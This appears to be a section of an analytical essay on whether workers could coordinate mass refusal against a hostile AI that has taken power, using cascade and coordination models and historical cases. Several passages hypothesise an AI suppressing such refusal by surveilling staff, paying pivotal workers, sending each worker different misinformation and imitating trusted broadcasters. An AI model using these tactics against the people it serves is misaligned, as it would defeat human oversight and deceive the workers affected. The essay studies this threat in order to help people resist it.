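On the first day, 4 percent stay home. The next group will join only once 5 percent are refusing, so nobody follows, and refusal stays at 4 percent even though 84 percent of these workers would refuse in the right circumstances.

If 2 percent of the workforce switches from "never" refusing to refusing "whatever others do", and nobody else changes their mind, 6 percent refuse on the first day. That is enough for the second group to join, which raises refusal to 16 percent. The third group then joins, raising it to 46 percent, and the fourth raises it to 86 percent.

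The original workforce has two stable equilibria, at 4 and 84 percent refusal, meaning that refusal returns to these levels after a small disturbance. If it fell from 84 to 70 percent for a day, the thresholds of the original 84 percent would still be met, so they would all stay home the next day. The tipping point is 5 percent, so an employer facing 84 percent refusal would have to get it below 5 percent to restore normal work, assuming that people use the same thresholds when deciding whether to go back. In Granovetter's simplest version of the model, nobody goes back.

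Real thresholds would probably vary more smoothly. If they follow a normal distribution with an average of 25 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points, there are equilibria at about 1, 14 and 100 percent refusal. The middle one is unstable: with slightly fewer refusers, refusal would shrink to about 1 percent, and with slightly more, it would grow until almost everybody had stopped working.

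Granovetter kept the average threshold at 25 and varied the standard deviation. As it increased, the number of rioters in a crowd of 100 rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. So disagreement among workers about when to refuse can make mass refusal more likely, because more of them are willing to refuse early. An employer that buys workers off with unequal offers runs this risk. If the offers made some workers much more loyal and others much angrier, the average threshold might not change, but the angry ones could start a walkout.

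All of this assumes that no worker goes back to her job because more people have refused, but a free rider might well do so. Suppose the 40 percent who refuse once 35 percent have done so would return whenever more than 60 percent were out, thinking the stoppage could succeed without them. In the workforce with 6 percent committed, refusal would climb to 86 percent, drop to 46, and keep swinging between the two. Granovetter noted that a crowd may never settle if some of its members leave when too many others have joined. His example was cautious rioters who join when half the crowd has and leave when 90 percent has, fearing official reprisals.

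### Stopping a cascade with money

The employer can also change the thresholds. If it gives the second group a pay rise that lifts their threshold from 5 to 8 percent, refusal stops at 6 percent. By raising pay for a tenth of its workforce, the employer keeps that group and another 70 percent who would have refused after them.

In the earlier example based on Kuran's model, each extra percentage point of refusal made refusing $160 more attractive to a worker. A bonus of $480 for staying would therefore raise a threshold by three points. Suppose there are a million workers and the employer knows which group each belongs to. The cost of stopping the cascade then depends on when it acts:

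| Already refusing | Workers to hold back | Their threshold rises | Bonus each | Total cost |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 6% | 100,000 | from 5% to 8% | $480 | $48 million |
| 16% | 300,000 | from 12% to 17% | $800 | $240 million |
| 46% | 400,000 | from 35% to 47% | $1,920 | $768 million |

If the employer waits two more rounds, stopping the cascade costs sixteen times as much, because the later groups are larger and the number of people refusing is further above their thresholds. The amounts are invented, and different thresholds would give a different pattern, but whenever a cascade accelerates like this, the employer has a strong reason to act early. An employer that couldn't tell the groups apart would have to pay $480 to all 940,000 people still at work on the first day, or about $451 million. The fourth premise of the argument for collapse is that refusal spreads faster than the employer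 can respond, but an AI that monitored its staff closely might notice the first refusals within minutes and know whom to pay.

### One workforce or thousands of crews

A cascade could also start at one power station and not at another with similar staff. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 people gathering at random in a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 percent is equally common. By chance, 37 percent of the crowds would have nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody would riot. Another 14 percent would have one person with a threshold of 0 but nobody with a threshold of 1 percent, so that person would riot alone. About half the crowds would therefore have at most one rioter, and some of the others would riot, though they all came from the same population.

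The same chance variation makes a riot or walkout somewhere very likely. If each crowd had a 10 percent chance of becoming a large riot, ten crowds would produce at least one about 65 percent of the time. If each of fifty power stations had a 10 percent chance of a walkout, the chance of at least one walkout would be 99.5 percent. It is therefore much easier to predict that sudden walkouts will happen somewhere than that a general one will.

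Whether a local walkout spreads depends partly on who can see it. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (Lustick and Miodownik, 2019) simulates Kuran's theory on a computer to find out how often cascades happen. With some refinements, the simulation produced the rare but sweeping cascades Kuran described. The chance of a cascade depended considerably more on how much the early followers knew about everyone else's behavior than on how influential the first movers were. These results are evidence about what Kuran's assumptions imply, but they can't show whether people behave as he assumed.

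Refusal could spread more or less widely if workers pay attention only to the people near them. Suppose workers in the original workforce, where 4 percent are committed to refusing, look only at their own crews of 20. About 56 percent of crews would contain at least one committed refuser. One refuser is 5 percent of a crew, which is enough for the second group to follow, although they would have kept working if they had looked at the national figure of 4 percent. If 6 percent are committed, workers who look at the national figure would start the full cascade, but 29 percent of crews would have no committed refuser to follow.

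Friendship also has mixed effects. Granovetter simulated crowds in which people gave more weight to their friends' behavior than to strangers'. When he added friendships to the crowd in which everybody had rioted, the most common result was a single rioter, because friendships upset the exact order in which people had been joining. In the crowd where the riot had failed without friendships, adding them rarely brought the total above five or ten rioters.

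People also sometimes act out of character. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran Granovetter's model with groups of 100 and the standard deviation of thresholds at its critical value of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. When people departed from their thresholds at random, about 3 percent of the time on average, all the groups reached full participation within 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 took about ten rounds, while groups of ten remained very unpredictable. Random behavior could also start a cascade in a group that had too few committed people to start one otherwise.

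The workforce stuck at 4 percent shows how this could happen. If it has 1,000 workers, 40 refuse, and the second group will join once 50 do. Suppose each of the other 960 has a 1 percent chance of losing patience and staying home on a given day. There is about a 49 percent chance that at least ten do. If that happens, the second group follows, and refusal keeps growing even if those ten return to work the next morning. But their colleagues have to believe the absences are refusals, so ten people out with flu would not have the same effect unless colleagues mistook them for refusers.

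### Leipzig, 1989

Researchers who write about cascades often cite the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, in communist East Germany. About 5,000 people marched on September 25, 1989 (city museum Runde Ecke Leipzig, *September 25, 1989*), and the surprised police did not intervene. A week later up to 20,000 marched (Runde Ecke Leipzig, *October 2, 1989*), and police met them with shields, batons and dogs. The crowd on October 9 is usually put at 70,000 (German History in Documents and Images, *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig (October 9, 1989)*). Massive security forces were waiting, but local leaders chose restraint. Two weeks later the crowd reached an estimated 250,000 (German History in Documents and Images, *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*). The Berlin Wall fell on November 9.

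The most famous of these numbers, 70,000 for October 9, is probably wrong. *LEGIDA gezählt* (Pravemann and Poppe, 2015) cites later work by the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp, who found that this was an arbitrary estimate and put the crowd at 124,500 to 166,000. If he is right and the other estimates are sound, turnout grew six- to eightfold in the week before October 9, and then at most doubled over the next two weeks. It would be hard to work out people's thresholds from numbers this uncertain.

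Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, analyzed 42 of the Monday demonstrations, in five cycles from 1989 to 1991. She argued that they undermined the regime by revealing to many people how bad it was. The marches died away slowly once they had less to reveal. This explanation only partly applies to a hostile AI, because its workers would already know it was hostile. They could still learn from a walkout about one another and about the AI's weaknesses.

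Other things changed from week to week besides turnout. Tens of thousands of people had left the country over the summer, and East Germany closed its borders on October 3. On October 17 the party newspapers reported a Leipzig demonstration for the first time, without condemning it. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Peaceful Revolution* (2025), demonstrating no longer threatened a person's livelihood from then on. So part of the growth after October 9 may have come from people whose thresholds fell because marching became safer, including some who would have stayed home in September no matter how many others marched.

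The marchers also protested on Monday evenings and could go to work on Tuesday. They risked a beating, prison or the loss of a job, and on October 9 they had reason to fear worse, but taking part did not in itself mean giving up wages. Leipzig is good evidence that open opposition can grow within weeks under a frightening state that is also the employer of last resort, but weaker evidence that people would stop working for such a state.

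### What experiments have found

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of 1961 and 1962 are a closer parallel to refusing a task. An experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) collects the results of 21 versions, with 740 participants. In the standard version, 25 of 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts. In another version, where two actors posing as fellow participants defied the experimenter, only 4 of 40 did.

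If the two groups of 40 were alike, 15 people would have refused alone and about 21 more would have refused only after seeing others do so. But since both colleagues refused, this version can't show what people would do if two refused and seventeen carried on. The participants also didn't lose a job by refusing.

In another version of Milgram's experiment, though, a colleague operated the switch while the participant only read out the words for a memory test, and 37 of 40 participants continued to the end. A technician who keeps the electricity flowing to a hostile AI is probably more like the person reading the words than the one at the switch. Milgram did not test whether two defiant colleagues would have changed the minds of those 37. When the victim was a friend or relative, only 3 of 20 participants continued to the end, which is some reason to expect more refusal from workers whose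 families are at risk.

*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola et al., 2018) tested how large a committed minority must be to change what a whole group does. People in online groups of 20 to 30 met in pairs and earned money if both gave the same name to a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced people who always used a different one. Minorities of less than about 25 percent failed to change the group's choice, and larger ones generally succeeded.

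The tipping point in a workforce could be far above or far below the experiment's 25 percent. People in the experiment had no reason to prefer the old name except that others used it, so they lost nothing by switching once they expected their partners to. A worker who joins her colleagues in refusing to work loses her pay, which could make the tipping point much higher. It could also be much lower, as in the workforce that tips at 5 percent. The level depends on how workers' thresholds vary, and the experiment held constant most of what would make them vary.

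*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) describes laboratory groups whose preferences gradually moved away from an established choice, but in which anyone who abandoned it before the others lost money. A threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would change in 96 percent of cases. Many groups kept to the established choice after it had become bad for them. This happened even when members set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high. Most groups did change when the researchers helped them reach a shared understanding of the benefits of changing.

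These results support the model's logic and show how a workforce could keep working even when nearly everybody would be better off stopping. But the researchers knew roughly what each person's threshold should be because they had set the payoffs, and nobody would know the thresholds of the staff at several thousand power stations.

### Predicting a cascade beforehand

Granovetter admitted that thresholds are hard to measure before people act. He described an attempt by David Dozier to estimate them from records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 of the villages to estimate how women's thresholds depended on their characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold model did far better than ordinary statistical methods when these characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, with many predictions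 almost exactly right, but it did worse when they explained less than half. However, some of the characteristics may have been consequences of adopting family planning, which would have made prediction look easier than it was.

Workers facing a hostile AI would have no earlier cases to learn from. Their thresholds for joining an ordinary strike might be some guide, but Granovetter thought thresholds depend on the situation, and the stakes would be very different. A forecaster could defend saying that sudden mass refusal is possible in a calm workforce, but would have little basis for putting the chance at 20 or 80 percent. A prediction that the calm will last would be just as uncertain. In the worked example, changing the thresholds of 2 percent of the workforce raised refusal from 4 to 86 percent, and no realistic survey could reliably detect a difference that small in what people would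 do.

The technology writer Tom Slee made a related objection to Kuran in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012). He argued that observers can identify hidden opposition only after an uprising. Secret surveys could partly solve that problem, but they would be much less useful for finding out how many colleagues each opponent is waiting to see refuse first.

Slee also complained that the network models built on Granovetter's work give little attention to organizations, shared identity and trust because these are hard to simulate. Research on East Germany supports his point about organizations. Opp and Gern (1993), in *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation*, attributed the demonstrations to political events combined with existing ways of coordinating. Buggle, Deter and Lange (2025), in *Networks of Dissent*, traced the careers of more than 1,600 Protestant pastors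 and found that a link between pastors in two cities raised the weekly chance of protest spreading from one to the other by up to 4.9 percentage points.

That was an increase of more than 60 percent, according to Berliner Zeitung, because protests were still rare. Pastors who liked protest might have chosen to live in rebellious cities, so Buggle and colleagues also looked at only the links from first jobs, which the church usually assigned. They estimated that there would have been about 380 protests over ten weeks without the pastors' networks, instead of 566. The networks helped a great deal, but about two-thirds of the protests would have happened anyway.

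Organizations can lower thresholds by telling members who else will take part and helping those who lose their pay. Mass refusal is therefore more plausible in a workforce that still has unions, churches or professional associations that the AI doesn't control. If the AI has broken them up, Leipzig is a less useful precedent, because the East German church gave people somewhere to meet before they marched. But Lohmann noted that in Italy and West Germany the number of protests peaked when the number of unorganized ones did, so organizations may matter less once refusal is widespread.

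Most cascade models also assume that protesters are safer in larger numbers. Slee thinks this assumption is weak, since a government can ignore a small protest but not a huge one, and Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there. Numbers did not protect East Germans either in June 1953, when strikes and protests spread across the country within two days and Soviet troops crushed them. The government announced 25 deaths, but archives opened after reunification suggest there may have been hundreds.

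The danger to workers who refuse might rise and then fall as more of them join. An employer can dismiss the first 4 percent and carry on, but dismissing 86 percent would itself stop the work. Between those levels, it might punish some workers to deter the rest. If the danger were greatest at around 16 percent, workers who had planned to refuse once 12 percent had done so might decide to wait for more, and refusal would stall there. Anyone predicting that refusal will spread from 6 to 86 percent therefore needs a reason to think that the employer can't or won't use force along the way.

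Finally, people remember the cascades that succeeded. On September 25, the Leipzig marchers turned back at Richard-Wagner-Platz for no apparent reason. If they had never marched again, few people outside the city would know about them. Granovetter pointed out that we mostly observe outcomes and assume that people wanted what happened. Slee complained that Kuran wrote at length about the fall of communism but didn't discuss why Germans and Italians didn't overthrow fascism from within.

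Suppose a small group of early refusers preceded each of ten sudden collapses, but small groups also refused in ninety other places where no collapse followed. The chance of collapse after an early refusal would be only 10 percent, and historians who studied only the ten collapses would overestimate how well early refusals predict them. Nobody has a complete count of the places where refusal failed to spread. Macy and Evtushenko's simulations suggest there could be many, since three-quarters of the groups that followed their thresholds exactly failed to tip, even though their members came from the same population as the groups that tipped.

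## Knowing that others will stop

Workers in a cascade can wait to see how many colleagues have refused before they decide. But if the employer dismisses anyone who walks out in a small group, hardly anyone will want to go early, so a stoppage has to start with many people walking out at once. Each worker must then predict what the others will do, knowing that they are trying to predict what she will do.

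### Private news and public news

*Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) describes two co-workers riding home at opposite ends of a crowded bus. A friend on the sidewalk shouts to them both to come for a drink. Each would like to go, but only with the other. If one of them can't tell whether the other heard the shout, she stays on the bus, even if he did hear it. If she sees him look up but doesn't know whether he saw her, she may still stay on, because he may think she missed it and stay on too.

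Suppose a leaked memo shows that a hostile AI has nobody ready to replace the 300 operators at a power station. If each operator reads it alone at home, they may all still go to work because each fears being the only one who knows. If somebody reads it aloud in the canteen, everyone there can see the others listening. The memo becomes common knowledge in that room, and people who were willing to leave together now have a reason to expect that others will leave too.

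In a village in Oaxaca, Mexico, the political scientist Eric Arias tried something similar with a soap opera about violence against women. According to *Elevating Common Knowledge* (Chwe, 2015), it did not significantly change the attitudes of people who listened at home on a CD player, but it did change the attitudes of those who heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting. Attitudes are easier to change than jobs, and people at the meetings may also have discussed the program.

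*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* reports an experiment in which participants chose between a safe profit from working alone and a larger one that they would get only if a partner also chose to work together. More of them took the risk when the payoffs were common knowledge than when both partners merely knew them.

People don't think through an endless chain of "she knows that I know", and Chwe's examples suggest they don't have to. People who sit facing one another can see at a glance that everyone is paying attention. News travels further through loose acquaintances, but Chwe thinks close friends often act together more easily because a person's close friends tend to know one another, so each has a better idea of what the rest have heard. A power station crew has that advantage, though two crews in different cities may not.

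### The regime-change game

Economists have a method for working out how much refusal to expect when people must guess at one another's choices. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) applies it to speculators attacking a currency, which pays only if enough others attack too. The same method applies to workers deciding whether to refuse to work for a hostile power. A worker who refuses loses c whatever happens. If enough people refuse, the power falls, and each refuser also gets a private benefit, b, that those who stayed do not. Everyone decides at once, and each worker has her own slightly wrong estimate of the share of the workforce that must refuse for the power to fall.

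Workers whose estimates make the power look weak enough will refuse, and the rest will stay. A worker exactly on the borderline doesn't know whether most of her colleagues have more encouraging estimates than hers or less encouraging ones. To her, every level of refusal from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. If the power falls once a share s has refused, she therefore puts its chance of falling at 1 − s. Because she is on the borderline, refusing and staying must be equally attractive to her:

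b × (1 − s) = c

so s = 1 − c/b

The power falls if the share of people who must refuse to bring it down is below 1 − c/b, and survives if that share is higher. *Inspiring Regime Change* (Morris and Shadmehr, 2023) gives a short proof that this result holds whatever the pattern of errors in people's estimates, as long as nobody knows where she ranks in hopefulness among her colleagues.

If c is 2 and b is 5, workers can bring down a power if no more than 60 percent of them need to refuse. If c is 4, that limit falls to 20 percent. In the assurance game, the technician would lose $5,000 by refusing and gain $8,000 worth of pride if her refusal worked, so the limit is 37.5 percent. The power's defeat is also worth $2 million to her, but this doesn't affect the limit because she would get that benefit even if she kept working.

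If those who stayed benefit from victory as much as those who refused, b is zero and nobody refuses. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026), which applies the model to coups, likewise treats a positive b as a condition for any coup. The free-rider problem is built into the model because it assumes so many participants that no one person's choice changes the outcome.

Slight uncertainty can prevent a refusal that would have benefited everyone. Suppose c is 4, b is 5 and the power would fall if 30 percent refused. Every worker knows this figure to within a percentage point, and each would gain 1 if they all refused. They all stay because 30 percent is above the limit of 20 percent. If the figure were common knowledge, they could all refuse, since each could expect the others to do the same. But they could also all stay, so announcing the figure would make mass refusal possible without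 guaranteeing it.

Public news can also move people more than its content alone would justify. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, people estimate how favorable conditions are. Acting is never worthwhile if conditions are below 0, and is worthwhile even for someone acting alone if they are above 1. If a public forecast puts conditions at 0.5, people act when their own estimate is above 0.5. Suppose the forecast rises to 0.6, and the errors in the forecast and in each person's private information both have a standard deviation of about 0.8. The higher forecast raises everyone's estimate, and it also lowers the estimate at which they act to about 0.43, because each person knows that the others have heard it.

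Organizers can try to raise b by inspiring pride in having helped to make history, which Morris and Shadmehr call "pleasure in agency," a term from the political scientist Elisabeth Wood. A leader can inspire this pride in any number of people, since one person's pride doesn't reduce another's, but there is a limit to how much a leader can inspire in each person.

In their model, a leader can also ask for too much. Suppose the pride is worth at most $8,000 to anyone, each day off work costs $250, and the power falls if workers withhold enough days in total. If the leader asks for 20 days, 37.5 percent of workers take part in the borderline case, for an average of 7.5 days per worker. If the leader asks for 16 days, half take part, for an average of 8 days, the highest average the leader can achieve.

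Morris and Shadmehr find that differences among potential rebels make success less likely, but in Granovetter's simulations wider differences could set off a mass riot. One reason may be that Granovetter's rioters can watch the boldest people go first, while everyone in Morris and Shadmehr's model has to choose at the same time.

### When news of a crowd keeps people at home

The regime-change game assumes that people are keener to join when they expect others to. The Hong Kong experiment that found the opposite took place around the city's annual democracy march on July 1, 2016. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, asked university students a week beforehand whether they planned to march and how many of the other participants they thought were planning to. On the day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure, 17 percent.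 Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone. The students' answers, converted from percentages into numbers of people, were:

| Earlier guess about others' plans | Marched, if not told the figure | Marched, if told the figure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Too low | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Too high | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students who had guessed too low learned that more people were planning to march than they had thought, and they became less likely to go. Those who had guessed too high became more likely to go. These opposite effects are what we would expect if students were responding to expected turnout. However, only 37 of the 1,234 students marched, and the evidence for the drop among students who had guessed too low is fairly weak.

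Cantoni and colleagues suggest three explanations. Students may have thought a large march would succeed without them. They also thought a larger march was more likely to provoke a crackdown. And going to a small march may do more to show friends that a student is committed. Students who marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they had expected had more strongly anti-government friends than other marchers did.

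The free-riding explanation would apply at least as strongly to workers who would lose their wages. But Cantoni and colleagues think encouragement may work better in a one-off confrontation that ends with either a dictator's fall or the movement's defeat. Hong Kong had marches every year, and its government still protected basic rights of assembly. A decisive walkout against an AI would be closer to the one-off case, although a series of one-day strikes might resemble Hong Kong.

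Organizers would therefore have to be careful about what they announced. If they said that 90 percent of workers were leaving, a worker might conclude that they didn't need her to leave too. She would have more reason to join if they said they had 44 percent and needed 45, but only if she trusted the count.

Small protests may also build the habit of taking part. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2020), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues indirectly paid Hong Kong students to attend one march and found that these students were more likely to attend another a year later, even though their political beliefs hadn't changed. If that holds for workers, a one-day stoppage could make a longer one easier without changing anyone's opinion of the AI.

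### Who controls the news

An employer can prevent a walkout even if its workers hate it. In 2013, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts showed that the Chinese government took a similar approach to censorship. They collected millions of social media posts before censors could delete them, then checked which ones disappeared. Harsh criticism of officials often stayed up, but posts about events that might lead people to act together tended to disappear, even when they supported the government.

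A ruler can also distort what people hear. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2011) models a regime that secretly makes itself look stronger than it is. The citizens are rational and know the regime has reason to do this. In the 2007 version of the paper, the manipulation improves the regime's chances even if citizens also have good private information that the regime hasn't manipulated. A worker with a trustworthy source of her own still has to guess what her colleagues believe.

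*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. Weather that normally brings people out to protest had less effect where the police had already invested in the technology. Street cameras could also stop workers from meeting to plan a strike, though they don't stop people from staying at home.

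An AI employer could probably do all of this better than a state. It could read every message its staff sent, without the many censors a government needs. It could also tell each worker something different. *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022) finds that a regime's best strategy is to tell some people its true strength and others a slightly higher figure, so that nobody knows which figure they got. This can prevent coordination in cases where no public statement would. A state would struggle to send different messages to millions of people, but an AI that already spoke to each worker through an earpiece could do it easily.

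An AI would also have less need than a dictator to gather people together. Dictators hold rallies to show how much support they have, but rallies sometimes reveal how many people oppose them. In December 1989, Romanian television was broadcasting live when a crowd in Bucharest booed Nicolae Ceaușescu, who fled the next day. If an AI addressed its workers one at a time, they would never have such a chance to see that others opposed it too.

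The AI would have some disadvantages too. Its workers would distrust what it told them because they would know it was hostile, though Edmond's model suggests that distrust wouldn't fully protect them. Obvious censorship can also create common knowledge. If every phone in a town stops working on the same evening, everybody knows that everybody else has noticed.

To offset the AI's control, workers would need channels that it didn't run and that they knew their colleagues used. In Edmond's model, more information helps a regime survive but more reliable information hurts it, and a given percentage increase in reliability has twice the effect of the same increase in quantity. One reliable broadcaster could therefore hurt the AI, even though a large number of messages on a network it controlled could help it. A government beyond the AI's control could broadcast at a fixed hour, as governments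 in exile did during the Second World War. Because an AI could imitate a broadcaster's voice, workers might also need to confirm the message face to face, at church or over lunch.

Even a rumor can coordinate people much as an announcement can, if it is widely known. *The Power of Whispers* models a revolution in which citizens hear a rumor that may be false and learn how others are taking it by discussing it with one another. Workers could also agree on a signal that needs no network, such as turning off their house lights at nine o'clock.

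### Pledges that bind only when enough people sign

Workers who can communicate could agree to an assurance contract, a pledge that binds nobody until enough people have signed. If too few sign, everyone keeps working and nobody loses any pay. Suppose the required number is enough to defeat the hostile power, and that everyone who signs keeps the pledge. The technician's payoffs in the assurance game become:

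| | Enough others sign | Too few others sign |
|---|---:|---:|
| She signs | 2,003,000 | 0 |
| She doesn't sign | 2,000,000 | 0 |

Without the contract, refusing with too few others would have cost her $5,000. With it, signing is never worse than not signing, however few others she expects to sign. But if we leave out the $8,000 worth of pride, signing when enough others have signed leaves her with $1,995,000, and she does better by free riding on their sacrifice.

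An assurance contract helps a pessimistic altruist much more. The earlier worker was 99.9 percent sure that fewer than a tenth of her million colleagues would refuse, when half were needed. Her refusal was worth about $90, counting the benefit to everyone else, and cost $5,000. With the contract, she loses the $5,000 only if enough people sign, and she puts the chance of that at about 1 in 1,800. Her expected cost falls to less than $3, so she should sign.

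A crew of 20 could deal with free riding by requiring all 20 signatures, so that the agreement would depend on every member. This wouldn't work for a million workers, because a single loyalist could block the agreement.

Public pledges helped end footbinding in China, according to work by the political scientist Gerry Mackie that Chwe cites. Parents who disliked the practice still bound their daughters' feet because the girls would otherwise have had trouble finding husbands. Members of reform societies pledged publicly not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The practice was more than a thousand years old, and it collapsed within a generation. Once enough families had joined, keeping the pledge no longer hurt a daughter's marriage prospects, but workers who kept a pledge to stop working for a hostile AI would still lose their wages.

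An open list of names would also let the AI dismiss or bribe signers before the pledge took effect. Chwe describes Callisto, a reporting system that addresses a similar problem for survivors of sexual assault. A survivor can upload evidence that goes to the authorities only if someone else reports the same attacker. A pledge could likewise keep names secret until enough people had signed.

Workers would then have to trust whoever kept the list. The AI might also add false names, so that the pledge took effect before enough real workers had signed. The AI would then survive the walkout and know who its opponents were. Organizers could set a higher target or check identities in person, but either would slow them down.

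Genuine signers might also back out. In Hong Kong, 17 percent of students planned to march and 3 percent went, perhaps partly because a well-known bookseller due to lead the march pulled out that morning. If workers followed through at the same rate, about 106 of 600 signers would refuse to work. The pledges would be more believable if signers put down a deposit that they lost by going to work, provided the AI couldn't seize the money.

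### What staff at AI companies have done

The fastest recent example of a workforce committing to act together was at OpenAI, though the staff were trying to get their chief executive, Sam Altman, back. The board dismissed him on Friday, November 17, 2023. By early Monday, about 500 of some 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and by that evening more than 700 had. OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that he would return.

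Employees could see from the growing list how many colleagues had joined them. The letter also said that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who left, so they had somewhere to go. In the regime-change game, cutting the technician's loss from $5,000 to $500 would raise the limit from 37.5 to about 94 percent. A hostile power that controlled most jobs could prevent such offers, so workers would need help from employers or governments outside its control.

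The letter is weak evidence about whether people would refuse to work for an enemy. The signers liked the company and wanted to keep working there under Altman. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. They only had to threaten to leave, and since they got what they wanted within days, nobody found out how many would have gone.

In 2026, staff who were worried about AI itself mostly resigned individually or signed appeals. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February. In September, *Apocalipse da IA* (Isaac and Conger, 2026) reported that one Anthropic researcher's public resignation had put AI's possible dangers on companies' agendas. A resignation like that can become common knowledge in the industry even though the company can easily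 do without one person.

In July, senior staff from the biggest AI companies urged the US government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reported that by October, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also joined public campaigns to influence policy. A government slowdown would bind every company at once, so employees would sacrifice less than if they stopped work while competitors carried on.

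The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reported in November that researchers at Google DeepMind wanted release from nondisclosure agreements that kept them from speaking freely. Such agreements can leave each researcher unsure how many colleagues are worried, even if most are.

In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner recounts trying to organize opposition inside the company to a Pentagon AI deal. He lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and tried to make signing cause trouble inside the company. Senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in, but it then signed the deal quietly, and Turner left. The quiet signing gave Google's staff no single moment to act together, whereas OpenAI's staff had all heard about a dismissal on the same day and could rally around it.

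## How many workers must refuse, and which ones

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, so it hardly mattered how many of them the company could have done without. In a workforce of millions, it would matter a great deal. Refusal there could reach a tipping point without reaching a breaking point, or the reverse. The tipping point is the level beyond which refusal keeps growing without further outside pressure, and it depends on workers' thresholds. The breaking point is the level that leaves a hostile power short of the labor it requires, and it depends on how the work is organized and who can replace the people who leave.

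In the workforce described earlier, 4 percent refuse whatever others do and the tipping point is 5 percent, so refusal stays at 4 percent. That is enough to stop an AI that needs 97 percent of its staff. If another 2 percent also refuse whatever others do, refusal spreads to 86 percent, but an AI that needs only a tenth of its staff would still be able to run with the remaining 14 percent.

American air traffic control has come close to both cases. On January 25, 2019, during a government shutdown, ten controllers in Virginia and Florida called in sick on the day federal workers missed their second full paycheck. At the center in Virginia, six of the 13 controllers due to work were missing, according to Good Morning America (2019). CNN (2019) reported that the ten absences briefly halted travel at New York's LaGuardia airport and delayed flights at other major hubs. Nobody alleged that the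 ten had coordinated, and no wave of absences followed. President Trump agreed to reopen the government the same day, though Michigan Public (2025) noted that the disruption's role in this is open to interpretation. In 1981, about two-thirds of the country's controllers walked out, but most flights still flew.

### Why a few specialists can matter more than a multitude

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modeled work in which one failed task can ruin the whole product. The name comes from the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Leaving out capital and the number of tasks, his formula for output is:

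output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × output if everyone works perfectly

In Kremer's model, each q is the share of the product's value that remains after one worker's task. With 20 tasks and a q of 0.95 for each, output is 36 percent of the maximum. If a novice with a q of 0.5 replaces one of the 20 workers, output falls to 19 percent. If nobody does that task, output falls to zero. Kremer assumed that an employer can't make up for poor work by adding people, for example by replacing one good chef with two mediocre ones.

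However, an employer with many sites can move people between them. Suppose an AI runs 1,000 sites, and each needs ten different specialists. If 30 percent of the people in every specialty refuse at random, only about 28 sites will still have a full crew, but the AI can regroup the remaining workers into 700 full crews. It would also have 700 crews if 30 percent of a single specialty refused and everyone else stayed. So 300 people in one specialty could do as much damage as 3,000 spread evenly across all ten. The AI could work this out and offer those 300 whatever they asked.

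Some of the hardest people to replace are probably in chip factories. In his exchange with Cotra, Lee described thousands of people in Taiwan who each know something very specific, such as which settings prevent a certain fault in a certain machine. Lee suspects that these factories have already automated most of their routine tasks and need people largely to fix machines that break. Inexperienced or unwilling replacements could also do harm because, as Kremer pointed out, a mistake late in production wastes all the work before it.

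A job can also be a bottleneck without being hard to learn. In June 2026, a strike by ready-mix concrete drivers disrupted construction of major chip factories in South Korea, as Chen (2026) reported in *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*. Many people can drive a truck, but wet concrete hardens within hours, so builders can't stockpile it or ship it from abroad.

At remote sites, the work may depend on whoever lives nearby. Lee's examples include climbing telephone poles to replace cables and crawling under buildings to connect them. Suppose many mines each have four people who can restart the pumps, and any one of them can do it alone. If half of these people refuse, each independently of the others, about 1 mine in 16 will have no one to restart its pumps. If 86 percent refuse, more than half of the mines will have no one.

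Employers and governments try to protect bottlenecks from strikes. In November 2026, about 400 workers at the South Korean drug maker Samsung Biologics began a partial strike, but a court had ruled that key manufacturing operations must continue at normal levels. Nam (2026), in *Samsung Biologics labor dispute drags on as union stages another strike*, described the risk of major disruption as relatively low. A hostile power that controlled the courts could also forbid strikes in a few key jobs while letting everyone else walk out.

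### Recruiting from the whole world

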